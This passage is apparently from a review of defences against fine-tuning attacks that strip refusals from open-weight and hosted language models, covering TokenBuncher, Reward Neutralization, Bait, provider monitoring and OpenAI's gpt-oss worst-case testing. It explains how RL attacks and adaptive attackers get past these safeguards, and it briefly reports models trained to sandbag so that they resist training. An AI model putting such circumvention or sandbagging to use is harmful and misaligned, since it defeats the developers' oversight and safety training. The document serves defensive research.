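The weakened model opens with "Sure" almost half the time without the noise. Adding the noise makes it open with a random token half the time and almost never with "Sure". A real attack can also raise the logit of "Sure" directly, but only after the model samples that token, which the noise makes very unlikely.

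To create the noise, the algorithm draws a number $u_v$ between 0 and 1 at random for every token $v$ except the expected one, $y_t^\star$, and divides each number by their sum:

$$\tilde u_v=\frac{u_v}{\sum_{v'\neq y_t^\star}u_{v'}}$$

It then trains the model towards a mixture of the expected token and the noise, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TN}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-(1-\lambda)\log\pi_\theta(y_t^\star\mid x,y_{<t})-\lambda\sum_{v\neq y_t^\star}\tilde u_v\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

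where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$ and $\lambda$ is the share of probability that goes to the noise. Feng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. They made the Token Noiser a separate loss because a single reward for a whole response could hardly describe the desired probabilities of thousands of tokens.

The algorithm draws new random numbers each time, so over many draws every unlikely token receives the same average share. This makes the loss close to label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to leave a little probability on every wrong answer. Removing the old ranking of unlikely tokens probably protects the model more than any particular random pattern does.

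The noise raises entropy, which the rest of the defence is meant to lower. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\lambda$ at 0.01, a model that matched the target exactly would have an entropy of about 0.17 nats per token and would put at least one stray token into about 39% of its 50-token refusals. Feng and colleagues report that protected models still refuse coherently, so the entropy reward presumably keeps the noise below its target.

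The extra entropy does not necessarily help an attacker. Razin and colleagues' theorem depends on how much rewards vary, and a sensible judge scores gibberish as low as a refusal, so the rewards stay equal even when the responses differ. If the judge wrongly scored gibberish as a harmful answer, the attacker would end up with a model that writes more gibberish.

Feng and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the Token Noiser is mainly responsible for limiting harmful abilities. After an attack, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47% on WMDP-evil without it and 8% with it. It is less clear why noise along refusals has such a broad effect, since the loss changes which tokens can follow the text of a refusal and does not directly train the model on what would follow the opening of a compliant answer.

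### Alternating between the two losses

Because the two goals conflict, Feng and colleagues do not add the losses together. A weighted sum would need careful tuning, and long blocks of training on one goal could make the model forget the other. They switch between them instead. Out of $E$ training steps, the weight of the entropy part at step $e$ is

$$\alpha_e=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } e\le\lfloor E/8\rfloor\\[2pt](e-\lfloor E/8\rfloor)\bmod 2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

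and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}=\alpha_e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{EaR}}+(1-\alpha_e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TN}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{EaR}}$ is the GRPO loss with entropy, or KL divergence for harmless requests, as the reward. The first eighth of training uses only this loss, so that refusals are stable before the noise arrives. After that, the two losses take turns, one step each. Training lasts 200 steps, which gives 113 steps for the entropy part and 87 for the Token Noiser. The Token Noiser steps skip harmless requests, so if the noise spills over into ordinary answers, the KL reward has to correct it in the steps between.

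## How well do these defences hold up?

Both defences held up well in their designers' tests, but the evidence for TokenBuncher is much stronger. Feng and colleagues tried many kinds of attack on it and measured its side effects, whereas Cao tried one kind of attack on Reward Neutralization and measured only harmfulness.

### Reward Neutralization

Cao attacked standard and defended versions of three models with 200 steps of GRPO, using 20 new prompts for each of the two categories of harm. The table shows how the harm scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, changed during the attack.

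| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, defended | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, defended | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, standard | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B, defended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

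No defended model averaged above 2, while the standard models ended between 7.3 and 9.0. But an average of 2 could describe very different behaviour. The model may have answered every prompt with a refusal and a few harmless tips, which scored 2 in Cao's WiFi example, or more than a fifth of its answers may have scored 9 and the rest 0.

The defence may also have slowed the attack on Qwen2.5-7B without stopping it. The defended model's score was still rising at the end, and at step 200 it was close to what the standard model had reached by step 50. This would fit the theory, which predicts only a delay.

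Cao describes the defended models' answers as concise refusals, but one printed answer, from a defended model after 185 steps, is broken text: "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." The attack must have changed that model considerably, although the defence is supposed to leave the reward with nothing to reinforce. The defence may still have worked, since a broken model is no use to an attacker. But if many answers looked like this, the low scores don't show that the model still refused.

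Cao writes that the method preserves normal functionality but reports no test of ordinary ability. The paper does not measure how often the defended models refuse harmless requests, or how they behave in categories of harm left out of the defensive training. These gaps are serious because the method trains only on harmful prompts. Cao also argues that the protection extends to every reinforcement-learning algorithm, but tests only GRPO.

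### TokenBuncher against four algorithms

Feng and colleagues, who presented their paper at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026, attacked three protected models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) with four algorithms (PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++). They measured unsafe answers on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which gives 24 results. The table shows averages over the three models before the attack, and over the models and algorithms after it.

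| | No defence, before attack | No defence, after attack | TokenBuncher, before attack | TokenBuncher, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 13% | 63% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Helpfulness of harmful answers (0–10) | 3.5 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct on WMDP-evil | 15% | 54% | 10% | 8% |

The highest of the 24 results was 1.9%, or six unsafe answers out of 313. Booster, the best of the older defences in the same experiment, averaged 53%.

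The averages in the paper's text do not match its tables. The text reports an average of 0.28% unsafe answers after attacks, less than half the average in the tables. It also reports that TokenBuncher lowered the rate by 52.4%, whereas the tables show a drop of 62 percentage points. The 52.4 figure matches the tables only if the average includes results from before the attacks. The first error makes TokenBuncher look stronger and the second makes it look weaker, but neither changes the conclusion.

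The evidence is slightly more mixed for the smallest model. After the PPO attack, the classifier flagged under 1% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to HarmBench requests, but the larger judge model gave them an average helpfulness score of 2.6 out of 10, so at least a quarter must have scored above zero. That average is still below the original model's 4.0 before any attack.

On WMDP-evil, the multiple-choice test with malicious wording, every protected model scored lower after each attack than before it. The scores ranged from 3% to 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must often have refused or failed to choose an option.

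Some of this comes from the damage that the Token Noiser is designed to cause. After a GRPO attack, the protected Qwen2.5-7B's scores had fallen from 88% to 69% on grade-school maths, from 73% to 54% on competition maths and from 56% to 45% on MMLU-Pro. Without the Token Noiser, an attack left these scores almost unchanged. But a model that gets 45% on MMLU-Pro can still answer multiple-choice questions, so general damage can't fully explain a score of 8% on WMDP-evil. The malicious wording must still have triggered refusals or unusable text. The loss of ability is also much smaller than the total collapse that Feng and colleagues sometimes describe.

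### Side effects on ordinary use

The older defences made models worse for legitimate users, and TokenBuncher would be of little use if it did the same. The table compares each model with and without TokenBuncher, before any attack. The last two columns come from XSTest, which also includes requests that are actually unsafe.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | Complies with safe requests | Complies with unsafe requests |
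|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.0%, 82.8% | 65.4%, 62.8% | 44.9%, 43.3% | 90.8%, 88.4% | 18.0%, 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4%, 87.6% | 70.4%, 72.8% | 57.2%, 56.1% | 98.4%, 96.0% | 30.0%, 9.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 73.0%, 72.0% | 52.0%, 53.0% | 42.6%, 43.8% | 96.8%, 93.6% | 33.0%, 1.5% |

The nine ability scores fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, and four of them rose. The protected models refused two to three percentage points more of the safe requests and far more of the unsafe ones.

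A defence that makes a model predictable could also make its writing dull. Feng and colleagues checked for this with a benchmark based on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which rates elaboration, flexibility, fluency and originality. The average score was 4.2 both with and without the defence, and no individual score changed by more than 0.09. The protected Qwen2.5-7B's entropy on these tasks also looked similar to the original's.

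Users often want to train an open-weight model further. Feng and colleagues tested whether a protected version of Qwen2.5-3B could still learn from supervised training on a number puzzle and reinforcement learning on grade-school maths. It learned about as well as the original model in both cases. When they then attacked the retrained models, at most 0.6% of the answers were unsafe. The protection also survived DPO training on human preferences, with at most 0.3% unsafe answers, although they don't report how much the protected model learned from that training.

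A harder case is ordinary training that includes some harmful requests. When Feng and colleagues mixed a minority of harmful requests into maths training, the protected model gave almost no unsafe answers afterwards. They do not report its maths score, which matters because the Token Noiser damages a model as its refusals weaken. A customer whose data accidentally contained harmful requests might get a safe model that was worse at maths.

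Applying the defence should take little compute. The paper doesn't report how much, but the defensive training has twice as many steps as the standard attack, with the same batch size. The attacks took 1.3 to 1.8 GPU-hours, so three or four GPU-hours is a reasonable guess for models of this size.

### A larger model and a reasoning model

Feng and colleagues repeated the GRPO attack on a larger chat model and a reasoning model. The table shows unsafe answers on HarmBench first, then on StrongREJECT.

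| Model | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5%, 1.0% | 45.5%, 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with TokenBuncher | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.8%, 37.4% | 46.0%, 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with TokenBuncher | 12.5%, 12.1% | 11.5%, 12.5% |

The defence worked as well on the 14-billion-parameter model as on the smaller ones, and maths scores stayed within about two points of the originals on both models.

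The attack had almost no effect on the protected version of the DeepSeek reasoning model, but that version already gave unsafe answers to about one request in eight before the attack. TokenBuncher relies on earlier safety training, and the DeepSeek model often complied with harmful requests from the start, so the defence may have made some of its compliant answers, as well as its refusals, more predictable.

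That would also explain why the attack failed even though the protected model complied 12% of the time. The model may have nearly always complied with a few requests and nearly always refused the rest, in which case most groups of four answers would give GRPO no signal. If it had complied 12% of the time with every request, about 40% of groups would have contained both a refusal and a compliant answer, and the attack should have worked. Feng and colleagues do not report results for individual requests, so this is only a guess.

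This experiment is the only direct evidence on how well TokenBuncher works with reasoning models. It used one model and one algorithm, and did not test for hazardous knowledge or needless refusals. Feng and colleagues also do not report what happened to the chain of thought. The DeepSeek model is a poor stand-in for reasoning models with strong safety training, such as Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-20b, on which the defence might do better.

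### Where TokenBuncher's protection weakens

In the main experiments, the defender and the attacker both drew their harmful requests from BeaverTails. A real attacker's requests might look quite different, so Feng and colleagues also attacked the protected Qwen2.5-7B with three groups of requests from another dataset, Sorry-Bench, each less like the defender's data than the last. Unsafe answers stayed below 2% with the first two groups but rose to 13.5% on HarmBench and 14.1% on StrongREJECT with the third.

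These rates are still far below the unprotected model's 45% and 79% after the ordinary attack. But the average helpfulness rating on HarmBench was 5.3 out of 10, compared with 1.0 for the protected model before the attack. More than half of the answers must therefore have scored above zero, so the classifier's 13.5% probably understates what the attacker gained.

Adding a small sample of the unfamiliar requests to the defender's data and training for another 100 steps reduced unsafe answers to 0.5% or less. A defender can therefore fix a gap once it knows about it, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to cover enough kinds of request before release. Feng and colleagues consider this realistic for a large developer, but acknowledge that the protection is only as broad as the data.

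The second weak point is a supervised attack followed by an RL attack. TokenBuncher alone gave incomplete protection, since the model could become harmful again, though it lost some of its basic abilities. Feng and colleagues then added part of SEAM, the older defence that makes supervised attacks damage the model. With both defences, even a little harmful supervised training substantially reduced the model's abilities, and making it as harmful as an attacked, unprotected model reduced them severely.

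They measured this ability with maths problems, which may overstate the loss after supervised training. The paper does not report whether the combined version refuses harmless requests as often as SEAM alone did.

Feng and colleagues also changed the sampling settings, trained for up to 500 steps and tried an attack designed to reverse the reduction in entropy, but unsafe answers never rose much above 3%. The version without the Token Noiser lost its protection under the entropy attack. The researchers conclude that longer training cannot break the defence. That goes further than the evidence, since 500 steps would take only about eight GPU-hours on this model, and their theorem shows only that the training signal becomes small.

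### Tests by other researchers

No independent test of TokenBuncher or Reward Neutralization seems to have been published. Even a simple replication would help. Hossain and colleagues, for example, checked that Booster worked as intended before including it in their benchmark, and found that on Llama 2 7B it cut the StrongREJECT score after a fine-tuning attack from 0.18 to 0.03. Tests by outsiders can also reveal problems that designers did not look for. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that SEAM and another open-weight safeguard, TAR, were brittle outside the fine-tuning attacks they were designed for.

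*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for the principle behind the two defences. The researchers trained models to underperform on chosen tasks in biosecurity and AI research. Reinforcement learning then failed to bring out the hidden abilities, while the models still did well on related tasks. A model that avoids certain responses can therefore resist reinforcement learning in one area and remain useful in others. But these models had learned a strategy of underperforming, which differs from giving a short or predictable refusal. The researchers also see such resistance as a danger, because it could let a model undermine its own training.

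### Bait, a newer defence for hosted training

Bait, which Huang and colleagues published in November 2026, tests the customer's reward during training, so it cannot protect open weights.

The provider first trains a separate model to give harmful answers. During the customer's training, it replaces some of the policy's answers to each request with answers from this harmful model, without revealing which ones. In the main experiments, it replaced 6 of every 24. It then compares the average rewards that the customer gives to the two kinds of answer:

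$$\delta=\bar r_{\text{planted}}-\bar r_{\text{policy}}$$

If $\delta$ is zero or more, Bait treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in the group. Otherwise it leaves the rewards unchanged. The policy learns only from its own answers.

Suppose the attacker's judge scores the policy's three refusals 0 and its one compliant answer 1, and scores all the planted answers 1. Then $\delta$ is 0.75, so Bait changes the compliant answer's reward to −1. GRPO now gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 and each refusal +0.58, which trains the model to refuse instead of comply.

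The method can also mistake an ordinary reward for a harmful one. Early in training on a difficult task, nearly every answer fails and scores 0, so $\delta$ is zero and Bait reverses the rewards. At first, it did this to about 75% of the harmless groups. Huang and colleagues point out that the reversal does no damage when every reward is zero, because the advantages are zero either way. They do not address groups with a few successes, where Bait could penalise correct answers if the planted answers happened to do better. In practice, accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly fell.

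| Ordinary task mixed with harmful requests | Harm score without and with Bait | Task accuracy without and with Bait |
|---|---|---|
| Card game with arithmetic | 28.6%, 6.8% | 91.9%, 95.7% |
| Household chores | 59.4%, 14.5% | 50.1%, 49.1% |
| Online shopping | 61.1%, 22.0% | 62.0%, 61.1% |

In the card game, Bait kept the model about as safe as it was before training, when its harm score was 6.75%. The other two results are less certain because each is an average of three runs, and the harm scores with Bait had standard deviations of 11.5 and 14.0 percentage points. The defence must have worked much better in some runs than in others.

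More planted answers should make Bait less likely to miss a harmful reward. For $m$ planted answers in a group of $K$, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{miss})\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{\min(m,K-m)\,d^2}{2R_{\max}^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the expected value of $\delta$ under a harmful reward and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In their experiment, most planted answers scored between 6 and 10 and most of the policy's answers between 0 and 2, so $d$ was roughly 7 on a ten-point scale. With six planted answers, the bound comes to about 46%. The measured rate was below 10%, so the formula shows the trend but greatly overstates the risk. With one planted answer, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

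Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker raised the share of missed groups from about 5% to 30%, but the final harm score was only 6.2%. Bait was less robust with a single planted answer, and the same attacker then reached a harm score of 13.7%. Huang and colleagues tested only one strategy for such an attacker and left others to future work.

The tests used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and there was little harm to prevent on the larger ones. Without a defence, the attack raised the harm score of an 8-billion-parameter model to 11.2%, and Bait lowered it to 7.0%. The tests did not include gpt-oss-20b, on which the attack through Tinker had been very effective. The same judge model supplied both the attacker's reward and the final harm scores, so reward hacking could have affected the results. Huang and colleagues cite TokenBuncher and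 Reward Neutralization but do not compare Bait with either.

Bait added 3.8% to training time and 47% to the memory needed on each GPU, mostly because the harmful model has to run alongside the policy. The provider also has to keep that model secure and accept that customers who send harmful requests will receive some of its answers.

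## What can developers and fine-tuning services do besides changing the model?

Bait alters the training run. A fine-tuning service can also use simpler safeguards. It can check what a customer submits, monitor the training, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. The developer of an open-weight model has to do all its checking before release.

### What three services check

OpenAI is closing its reinforcement fine-tuning service, but its guide still describes a useful example of checks before and after training. OpenAI automatically screens the training and test prompts when a customer starts a job. After training, it tests the model in 13 categories, including instructions for illegal acts, violence, self-harm and hate. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail. A customer who pauses a job to try a partly trained model must also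 wait for a safety screening.

OpenAI lets customers supply the scoring rule, which it calls a grader, but limits what they can use. According to an Alignment Forum post, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, customers could not use human graders, other companies' models or fine-tuned models. As a result, customers cannot grade answers with a model they have trained to favour harmful ones.

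Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses GRPO for reinforcement fine-tuning, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Customers can train three models: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. Huang and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-20b through Tinker. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* explains that customers write their own code for the scoring rule when they train Qwen3 32B or gpt-oss-20b. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* describes an error shown when automated tests flag that a fine-tuning job may break Anthropic's licence terms. Amazon can therefore screen training jobs, but this error concerns Anthropic's models, which are not among the three.

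Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) for Tinker forbid harmful uses and make customers responsible for their training data. The company may review what customers do, automatically or by hand, and suspend those who break the rules, but it accepts no obligation to monitor. It may also let customers download the weights of open models they have trained. The company can't monitor or withdraw a model after it has been downloaded, so any checks have to happen before then.

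### Why screening the prompts is not enough

The training file for a supervised attack contains the harmful answers, so screening can detect them, but it can also fail. Hossain and colleagues describe earlier attacks that disguised the harmful data or mixed a little of it into ordinary data.

In an RL attack, the customer submits only prompts and a scoring rule. The same prompts can serve opposite purposes. Liu and colleagues used the same 64 requests to remove refusals and, with the reward reversed, to teach a reasoning model to refuse. The scoring rule can be ambiguous too, because an ordinary rule that rewards helpfulness will also give refusals low scores.

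| | Rule favours refusing | Rule favours complying |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Safety training | RL attack |
| Harmless prompts | Needless refusals | Ordinary training in helpfulness |

A provider therefore has to look at the prompts and the rule together. Before training starts, it could take each prompt that looks harmful, write one refusal and one compliant answer, and see which the customer's rule scores higher. Bait makes a similar comparison during training. But the provider still has to spot the harmful prompts, and Microsoft's attack worked with only one fairly mild prompt.

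Sometimes the provider may not have the scoring rule. Thinking Machines Lab writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that Tinker lets customers use their own loss functions and training loops. A customer who calculates the scores elsewhere doesn't have to reveal how.

The rollouts, which are the answers the model generates during training, are harder to hide. The customer submits no harmful answers, but the model must generate them for the attack to succeed, and in hosted training this happens on the provider's computers. The provider can run a moderation model on these answers and check whether the share of unsafe ones rises.

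A rising share of flagged answers is better evidence of an attack than a single alarm. If a job produces 20,000 harmless answers and the moderation model wrongly flags 1% of them, an innocent customer will cause 200 alarms. An attack that makes half of all answers unsafe would stand out. But if only 5% of the prompts are harmful and half of the answers to those prompts become unsafe, the flagged share of all answers rises only from about 1% to 3.5%. The provider could get a clearer signal by measuring the share only on prompts it has already marked as suspicious.

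Reward curves are much less informative, because the average reward rises in any successful training. OpenAI's service also records the length of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI notes that this often changes drastically in ordinary training. At each validation step, the service saves prompts, sampled answers and scores together. OpenAI's guide presents these records as a tool for customers, but a provider could also use them to look for attacks.

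Some customers have good reasons to train on harmful material, such as building a moderation model, and providers can approve these cases. AWS lets approved businesses adjust moderation settings for Nova Lite and Nova Pro, but keeps some controls fixed for everyone, including those that protect children (*Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025).

### Pulling the model back towards refusal

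A provider that runs the updates can also add something to the training objective. One option is a KL penalty. With a penalty of size $\beta$, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So if a model can only comply or refuse, and complying earns $\Delta$ more reward than refusing, training raises the log-odds of complying by at most $\Delta/\beta$. The table shows where training would end for a model that originally complies 1% of the time, with $\Delta=1$.

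| Size of the penalty, $\beta$ | Final probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

A large enough penalty stops the attack, but it would restrict honest customers just as much. With $\beta=1$, a customer's model that solves 1% of a set of difficult problems would improve to only 2.7%. The provider would also have to fix the scale of the rewards, since the penalty's effect depends only on the ratio $\Delta/\beta$.

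Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded despite a KL penalty, but that is weak evidence against using one as a defense, because they chose the penalty themselves as part of the attack. A provider would choose one strong enough to hinder the attack.

It could also apply the penalty only where it wants the model to stay the same:

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{customer}}(\theta)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{safety}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

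Here $J_{\text{customer}}$ is the customer's objective and $D_{\text{safety}}$ is the provider's own collection of harmful requests. The penalty therefore doesn't apply to the customer's task. TokenBuncher's KL reward similarly helps preserve the model's behavior on harmless requests, but preserving refusals during an attack is harder because the customer's reward directly discourages them. The model might also learn to refuse the provider's requests while complying with requests like the customer's.

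Another option is to mix in safety prompts and reward the model for refusing them. In the two-outcome model, with GRPO, the customer's harmful prompts and the provider's safety prompts push the log-odds of complying equally hard in opposite directions. If the customer's prompts make up a share $a$ of the training and the provider's a share $s$, the net push is

$$(a-s)\,g(p)$$

where $g(p)$ is the average push from one group at compliance rate $p$. The provider wins if its prompts outnumber the harmful ones. That is cheap when a few harmful prompts have slipped into an ordinary job, but it at least doubles the training when every prompt is harmful. This calculation assumes that the model treats all harmful requests alike, which favours the provider if the customer's prompts are unusual.

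Hossain and colleagues list adding safety data and extra loss terms among the established ways to defend a model during fine-tuning. GRPO can reinforce refusals only if the model produces some, so a provider should mix in safety prompts from the start.

### Testing after every adaptation

Developers and fine-tuning services can test the finished model regardless of how the customer trained it. This should catch an ordinary RL attack fairly easily, because the loss of refusals tends to spread well beyond the training prompts. Testing is less reliable against a backdoor, which makes a model behave harmfully only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Hossain and colleagues list backdoors among the known fine-tuning attacks.

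Microsoft advises teams to run safety evaluations alongside the usual ability tests whenever they adapt a model or build it into a larger system. Ability tests alone could miss an RL attack, which often leaves scores nearly unchanged. The advice also applies to teams that mean no harm, since Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful with little loss of ability. Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on harmless tasks can also weaken refusals slightly.

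### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing open weights, a developer can try to make the model as dangerous as possible and then decide whether the result is acceptable. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues point out that other developers had reported how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests, even though an attacker can modify the model.

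The researchers made three modified versions of the model, using the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They trained the first only to stop refusing requests, the second on biology tasks with a web browser, and the third on 264 competition hacking challenges with a browser and a command line.

Wallace and colleagues used the comparisons to judge whether a modified model could reach the "High" level of risk in OpenAI's safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. For this they chose OpenAI's closed model o3, because OpenAI had judged it to be below that level, and removed its refusals for the biology tests. They also used comparisons with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to judge whether the release would add much to what people could already do with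 those models.

| Compared with | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| Other open models | Usually the best, often by little | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at long answers about biological threats, worse at correcting laboratory protocols | Not compared |

The one-point lead over o3 probably means little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for the final release version, and o3 came first on that test too.

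SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. According to Wallace and colleagues, the biology version of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In the model card, OpenAI adds that SecureBio found o3 more reliable and thorough overall. By then, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 had also become competitive with the modified gpt-oss.

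Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model scored zero on the long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the biology version beat the experts' score of about 20%.

The original model never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. Supervised training and several ways of giving the model more attempts added no more than four percentage points. No model could complete any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. The remaining failures were mostly general ones, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches too early.

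OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified models did not reach the High level in either area. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

### Criticisms of the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. They trained on fairly little data, gave their agents simple tools, and did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Most of their tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

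OpenAI did not retrain the other open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. That strengthens the conclusion that the release added little risk. But the estimate of absolute risk still depends on how well OpenAI brought out the abilities of gpt-oss.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the method before release, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted five of the six urgent ones as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed.

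The last recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see how the modified models scored but not what score would have stopped the release. METR also notes that OpenAI's study did not cover the possibility that a biology company could retrain gpt-oss extensively and release the result for others to build on.

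Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add only a little risk and still raise the total to a dangerous level. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer who compares a model with existing open models also needs an absolute limit on risk.

### A similar test in 2026

At least one developer has published a similar test. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the lab fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with these tasks and performed about as well as existing open models.

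The company rightly does not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard for open weights. But it gives no scores for the modified models and does not say whether it trained them with reinforcement learning. The only training it describes was meant to make them comply, whereas OpenAI also tried to add new skills. There is therefore much less published evidence than for gpt-oss, and the conclusion again rests on a comparison with models people can already download.

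Thinking Machines Lab also proposes releasing powerful models in stages. A developer might first let a limited group use the model through its own servers, then offer wider access and hosted fine-tuning, and release the weights only if the evidence supports it. Until it releases the weights, the developer can monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines Lab has not yet settled what evidence should justify each step.

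### TamperBench

A developer could also test how easily others can remove a model's refusals, and TamperBench provides a standard set of attacks for this. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, none of which uses reinforcement learning. Eight are forms of supervised fine-tuning, including two on harmless data, and the ninth alters a model's internal activity while it answers.

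For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. Without this limit, an attack can look successful while ruining the model. For example, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B overall scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. In a smaller experiment, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were no harder to attack than related models with 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks without seriously reducing the model's ability. Tuning the Booster defence against a weakened attack lowered that attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The tuned defences they tested still failed against a full-strength attack.

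Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues that shows why such testing is useful. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other researchers test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred.

TamperBench's search over settings would also allow a fairer comparison of RL and supervised attacks than the published comparisons, which tried few settings for the RL attack. Hossain and colleagues designed the software so that others can add attacks. Until someone adds an RL attack, a good TamperBench result will be little evidence of how well a model resists one, because a defence that blocks supervised attacks may still be vulnerable to RL attacks, just as a defence such as TokenBuncher can block RL attacks and still be vulnerable to supervised ones.
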